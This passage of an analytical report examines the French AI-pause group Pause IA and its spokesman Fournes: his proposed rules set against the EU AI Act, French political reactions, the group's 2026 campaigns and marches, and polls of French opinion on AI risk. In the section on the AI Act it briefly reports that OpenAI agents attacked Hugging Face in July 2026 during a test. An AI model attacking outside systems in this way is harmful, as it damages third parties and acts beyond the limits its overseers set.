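Fournes is right, though, that the Act sets no ceiling. A developer who crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission but doesn't need its permission. This is the largest difference between the Act and the four rules he proposed to Gresea.

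| Fournes's rule | Nearest thing in the AI Act | What he would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation before any training run above a compute threshold | Duty to notify the European Commission | A power to refuse |
| Independent safety evaluation before release | Developers test their own models; the European Commission can order an evaluation | Outside testing of every such model before release |
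| Risk standards like those of aviation or nuclear power | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | A fixed limit that a developer must prove it has met |
| Emergency withdrawal of a dangerous model | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | A fast procedure designed for emergencies |

The authorisation rule matters most to his argument because it is the only one that applies before a model exists. Evaluation before release comes too late if the danger begins inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before a rule about release would have applied. Withdrawing a model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

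The aviation rule is the hardest to put into practice. Aviation regulators usually want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Designers can show this because they know how the parts fail and have decades of records. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Regulators who applied the standard honestly would have to refuse every application, so this rule alone could amount to a pause. Fournes might be happy with that, but he presents the rule as the minimum that other dangerous industries already meet.

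He also wants legal responsibility to stay with developers. He told Gresea that technology lobbyists try to shift it to users by describing AI as a mere tool. In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it was dropping a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

He is half right about the timing. The duties for new general-purpose models, which address his main concern, had applied since August 2025, months before the interview, and were among the first parts of the Act to take effect. But the European Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them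 until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay in 2026.

Fournes also worries about regulating one danger at a time. He says experts who look only at cybersecurity recommend stronger AI to defend against AI attacks, which speeds up the development that created the problem. This drawback is real, but defenders can't wait for a treaty when attackers already have a strong model, and a pause that left existing models in use would let those attackers keep theirs.

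### Has anyone in the French state listened?

Pause IA has had some contact with parliament, but how much is unclear. The main evidence is Fournes's remark to Gresea that sabotage would end the group's access to politicians. He implies that senators and members of the European Parliament have already met the group, but gives no names or dates. He could mean anything from a meeting with one sympathetic senator to formal evidence to a committee. No meeting with a minister is on record.

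Parliament's writing on AI points away from a pause. In late 2024 its joint office for science and technology published a report by Sabatou, a member of the Assemblée nationale, and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin. They had compared about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, and five of their 18 recommendations were for the Paris summit. They wanted to put global AI governance under the United Nations, which Pause IA could welcome, but they also wanted governments to stop focusing exclusively on risk. In their view, science fiction helps explain why AI arouses excessive hopes and fears that are "not always justified".

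The same office later held a public hearing on new developments in AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the opening speaker called the progress dizzying, then turned to jobs, the environment and copyright. Hiatus or a union would recognise these concerns, which already have support among voters.

The government has been even less receptive. In November 2023, while EU negotiators were finalizing the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI, and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Two years later, France and Germany called for a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. France has not put any of Fournes's four rules into national law. The closest official French policy has come to his demands is INESIA and the AI Commission's proposed World AI Organisation, both of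 which came from people who wanted more AI.

Even if Pause IA convinced the French parliament, it would be difficult for parliament to require authorisation for training runs. The AI Act sets common rules for the EU market, and a country that added its own licence for general-purpose models would probably face a legal challenge. France's main power is its vote among the EU's governments and its influence over Mistral, so Pause IA most needs to persuade ministers, who have so far opposed its position.

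## How does Pause IA seek public support, and how much has it won?

Fournes thinks a pause needs public pressure as well as good arguments, because politicians who already agree with him otherwise have little reason to act. He set out this theory in mid-2026 with Matilda da Rui, a colleague at PauseAI. They describe an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because her government wants the AI industry's investment and none of her voters have written to her about it. They argue that after six months of letters from voters, she could act on the same briefing and defend her decision to colleagues.

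Like the fund managers Fournes used to work with, she is safer being wrong with others than alone. He also compares her to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A full but ordinary one is safer than an empty one that is supposed to be wonderful, because nobody will blame you for following the crowd if dinner is bad. A visible movement would make her choice safer by showing that others support it.

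Fournes and da Rui list five conditions for an international pause:

1. A public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding.
2. Agreement among experts and other elites that a pause is the responsible choice.
3. Enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
5. The capacity to turn a sudden event, such as a serious AI accident, into political action.

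They say PauseAI can supply the public mandate, the political will and the ability to react to events, while other organisations persuade elites and draft the rules. The claim about political will is the hardest to accept. Fournes believes an agreement between the United States and China would be enough, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation whose leadership it no longer endorses. PauseAI's branches are better placed to persuade a European government to host negotiations, as Britain hosted the first AI summit.

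Fournes and da Rui concede that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a mass movement, but they argue that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to continue with AI. That is true, but it is also a reason to doubt that letters from voters would be enough.

### The European Parliament conference

Fournes and da Rui say they saw the problem at a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026. The Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář co-hosted it, and the panellists came from four political families. According to PauseAI, Fournes and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned MEPs about the race to superintelligence. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. PauseAI also called a demonstration outside the building for 23 February, the last day of a training meeting for about eighty activists from fifteen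 countries.

Fournes and da Rui report that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Elsewhere in the same account, they make the much stronger claim that an MEP at the conference, presumably Bricmont, "could not act without public support". Agreeing with campaigners but asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline to help. To show that public pressure works, PauseAI would need evidence that politicians who receive many letters then act differently from those who don't.

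Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, was more specific. He suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. This would come closer to Fournes's demands than anything in the Act. Fournes and da Rui credit the conference with the suggestion, but Benifei had already fought for binding rules on general-purpose models in the 2023 negotiations. The code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the restrictions could refuse to sign.

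### Fournes in the media

PauseAI said in December 2025 that French publications had covered Pause IA's protests in about 30 articles. It also said that Fournes had taken part in television discussions and many podcasts, with many of the podcast episodes passing 100,000 views. It named none of the articles, programmes or episodes, so its statement is the only evidence for these claims. Even if each view came from a different adult in France, 100,000 views would represent about 0.2% of French adults.

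Fournes has also spoken to more specialised audiences, including listeners of a podcast by the consultancy delaware that usually discusses the potential of AI. He argued there that AI's risks could be as devastating as the atomic bomb. The comparison understates how politically difficult a pause would be. Governments could limit nuclear weapons without asking anyone to give up a product, whereas a pause would mean giving up future products that many people expect to find useful.

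Fournes was due to speak and take questions alongside Jérémy Perret at a large AI conference in Paris on 11 December 2025. The long Gresea interview and his article for the Télécom Paris alumni review followed in the first half of 2026.

He is blunter when he speaks to PauseAI's supporters. In an interview PauseAI published when it appointed him, he said people were trying to build a "God-like entity" that would "most likely kill everyone". That is a much stronger claim than the 30% risk he quoted to Gresea. The 30% was his account of what researchers believe, so he may be more pessimistic than they are, but a television host could fairly ask him to explain the difference.

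### The campaigns of 2026

PauseAI's first coordinated campaign of the year targeted the AI summit in India in February. Twelve national groups took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. They used Activoice, a tool for sending a politician a personalised email in under a minute.

For the French municipal elections in March, Pause IA asked candidates to sign pledges on AI safety. Fournes and da Rui say this drew national press coverage, but they do not say how many candidates signed. Mayors can't stop a training run, but town halls handle building permits for data centres and decide whether to buy AI systems. The pledges probably mattered more as practice for politicians, since signing one in a local election is an easy way to take a first public position on AI safety.

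Pause IA then ran a campaign around the G7 summit, which France hosted in June, and turned it into a kit that other branches could reuse. Fournes and da Rui give no figures for participation or results.

"AI is not just coming for your job" is an international campaign that uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophic risk. In France, Le Monde relayed a public survey and Le Nouvel Obs published an opinion article. Pause IA held demonstrations in three cities at once, brought in six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. It estimates that supporters sent at least 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

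That is a small number, since a thousand emails split evenly among the 925 members of parliament would come to about one each. Fournes and da Rui argue that politicians judge such messages by their volume and the effort behind them, because a voter who takes the time to find the right person and think about what to say will remember the issue at the next election. Activoice removes most of that effort. It may be a good way to recruit people who later do more, but a politician who recognises the tool will probably discount the emails.

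### From one embassy to the other

Pause IA and another protest group, Stop The AI Race, called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty on AI. According to *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, a notice on the activist events calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, marchers would gather near the American embassy at 11 am, follow the Seine to a second rally near the Chinese embassy, and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The organisers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in China, to agree to stop the AI race. They also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

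The route made a difficult idea easy to understand, and it attracted some attention in advance. Eight days before the march, Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (2026), on the technology site Clubic, called the route highly symbolic in its headline.

The timing was unfortunate because the AI march coincided with three other protests in Paris. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026), published the evening before, first announced those three, which were one over police use of firearms, one about violence against children and one by the Gilets jaunes over the cost of living. It mentioned the AI march only further down, with its route. The authorities expected 30,000 to 60,000 people on the streets that day.

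It is unclear how many people joined the AI march. PauseAI describes a London march of about 300 people in February 2026 as the largest AI safety protest up to then. A Paris march of the same size would have been at most 1% of the expected crowds. Trump and Xi discussed AI a few days later and agreed vaguely on guardrails, but the subject was already on their agenda, and nothing connects the outcome to the march.

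### What the French think

French concern about AI goes far beyond Pause IA's membership. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Politico commissioned the research firm Public First to survey six Western countries. Public First is a British firm with no connection to Public First Action, the political group that Anthropic backs, as GZERO Media (2026) noted when reporting an earlier poll.

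*IA avancée* (Levy, 2026) reports the results of the firm's online survey of 2,094 French adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 62.3% thought advanced AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That total combines 26.6% who saw a moderate risk, 23.5% who saw a large one and 12.2% who considered destruction almost certain. Only 6.3% ruled out any danger.

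"Moderate" is vague, since one person may use it for a risk of one in ten and another for one in ten thousand. Without the moderate answers, the total falls to 35.7% of French adults.

Public First also gave people several choices between a more cautious position and a less cautious one.

| Subject | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models | Suspend development: 48.3% | Continue, for the benefits: 33.4% | 18.3% |
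| French competitiveness | Accept falling behind for safer AI: 42.6% | Refuse to fall behind: 40.2% | 17.2% |
| Warnings from inside AI labs | Sincere: 49.2% | Marketing: 25.4% | 25.4% |

With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about two points, so the lead for suspending development is solid, while the result on falling behind is close to a tie. These results suit Pause IA's demand for a treaty, which would not require France to stop alone. They also suggest that support would shrink if opponents persuaded people that France would lose out.

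Support for a suspension crosses party lines. It reached 55.8% among voters of the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% among those of Ensemble, and 48.4% among those of the far-right Rassemblement national. Ensemble is the alliance of President Macron, whose government was promoting the work that would be suspended.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, interpreted the survey results as a classic technology panic. He thinks people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience of it, and more than a third of French respondents rarely or never used it. But this does not easily explain the views of the youngest adults. Among people aged 18 to 24, only 4.8% never used AI, yet 55.3% wanted a pause, the highest share of any age group.

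Other polls from the same summer make French opinion look less settled. In June, Elabe polled 1,503 people for the Hauts-de-France region and found that 54% saw AI mainly as a threat and 45% mainly as an opportunity (Luo, 2026, *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显*). On regulation, 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, while 43% preferred a balance (Xinhua, 2026, *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)*). In a nine-country survey, 41% to 45% of people in France and four other European countries were neutral or unsure about AI's merits (Dessewffy, 2026, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*). Dessewffy concludes that the public wants rules rather than bans.

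These results don't contradict the September survey, because a person can be unsure whether AI is good and still want to suspend the most advanced models. But they suggest that many of the 48.3% don't hold that view strongly, and politicians have little to fear from voters whose opinion might change with the wording of the question.

### How much of this is Pause IA's doing?

Pause IA cannot take sole credit for the September figures, because the survey followed weeks of alarming news. In late July more than a thousand employees of American labs had called for a slowdown. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI development was out of control. Two days later the French site Atlantico published *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), on how seriously to take a 10% risk of extinction. Around the time of the survey, Dario Amodei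 renewed the call for a slowdown, with the support of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Warnings from the people building the technology probably reached far more French households than a volunteer group could.

Results from other countries also count against a large effect. In the United States, where Pause IA does not campaign, 63% of respondents feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), almost the same share as in France. Germans were much less likely to see such a risk, although PauseAI has one of its most active branches there. That branch had briefed more than 40 members of the German parliament and gathered the signatures of 152 professors for a statement on red lines. France and Germany differ in many ways, but if the branches were driving public opinion, Germans would probably be more worried.

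French caution about AI predates the campaigns of 2026. A 2025 YouGov poll of seven EU countries, including France, found that between 55% and 73% of respondents in each country put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI development. To show that Pause IA had changed minds, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after a campaign, ideally in cities with and without a local group.

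Pause IA's influence on policy is also hard to find. French ministers have adopted none of Fournes's four rules, and Benifei's suggestion remains the most concrete response from a politician. There is somewhat better evidence of influence for PauseAI's British branch, which organised a letter from 60 politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given Britain's AI safety institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. That doesn't prove the letter caused the change, but a campaign's influence is easier to check when it makes a narrow demand of a named target.

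Fournes could reply that public opinion was never the obstacle, since he and da Rui describe public concern as widespread but almost entirely unorganised. The September survey supports that description. If 48.3% of French adults want to suspend the most advanced models, about 26 million people share Pause IA's main demand, but the group had only a little over a hundred paying members in mid-2026, or roughly one for every 250,000 of those people.

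To close this gap, Fournes and da Rui rely more on personal contact than on publicity. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, and much less in the strength of their convictions. By that logic, Pause IA's ten new local groups matter more than its podcast views.

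Fournes is more than 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources. The growth in local groups is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for that much confidence, because groups started by enthusiasts are the easiest to found and the next ten may need far more help.

### Would a bigger movement keep its message?

Fournes and da Rui accept that if PauseAI grows quickly, it could drift from its focus on frontier AI or come to look hostile to technology in general, and that such a reputation would be slow to repair. Their main safeguards are the federation's shared rules and its power to revoke a branch's brand licence. They also refuse to associate PauseAI with general anti-AI sentiment.

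These rules bind PauseAI's branches but not the people who advertise or join their events. The calendar notice for the November march used the hashtag "StopIA" and listed it under ecology and under surveillance and repression. The same calendar listed *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l'IA-bsurde*, an evening in Paris nine days before the march, "dedicated to the struggle against artificial intelligence". The radical environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre organised the evening, which included discussions of "technofascism" and the exploitation of land and workers. A reader of the calendar could easily have taken the two events for parts of one movement, although Fournes wants the development of specialised AI to continue.

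Another possible criticism of the jobs campaign is that it blurs the message. Its defenders can point to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that appealing directly to existential risk may not be a viable way to mobilise people, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. The September survey shows that many French people will acknowledge the risk when a pollster asks about it, but answering a survey takes much less effort than joining a march.

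Fournes and da Rui answer that employment is only a way to start the conversation. They say that people who came to the London march worried about present-day harms came to support a pause on their own at the closing citizens' assembly. But those people had already chosen to attend a march that PauseAI helped to organise, so they were easier to persuade than most workers would be.

The bigger difficulty is that a pause would leave existing systems in use, so it would do little for someone already losing work to AI. A translator in that position might reasonably prefer a union that negotiates limits on how employers use the software. Pause IA can honestly offer to prevent later models from taking over more jobs, but it would have to explain to the people it recruits through the campaign that a pause would do little about the systems already in use.
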